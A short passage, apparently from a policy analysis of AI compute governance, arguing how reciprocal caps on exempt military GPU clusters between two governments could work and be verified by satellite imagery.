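Reciprocal caps deal more directly with rival military projects. Two governments might each agree to exempt no more than one cluster of 10,000 H100s, or its equivalent in processing performance, but a cluster that size could still do large training runs. The cap would have to be about 790 chips to keep an exempt site from reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a year. That is close to the export rule's threshold for foreign data centers and far too small for the classified cluster.

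A larger cap could still be useful because it gives each government a definite number to check. If the cap were one cluster, satellite pictures of a second secret data center would be grounds for demanding an inspection. The same pictures would not show a violation under an unlimited exemption, because the other side could call the second site military and be within its rights.
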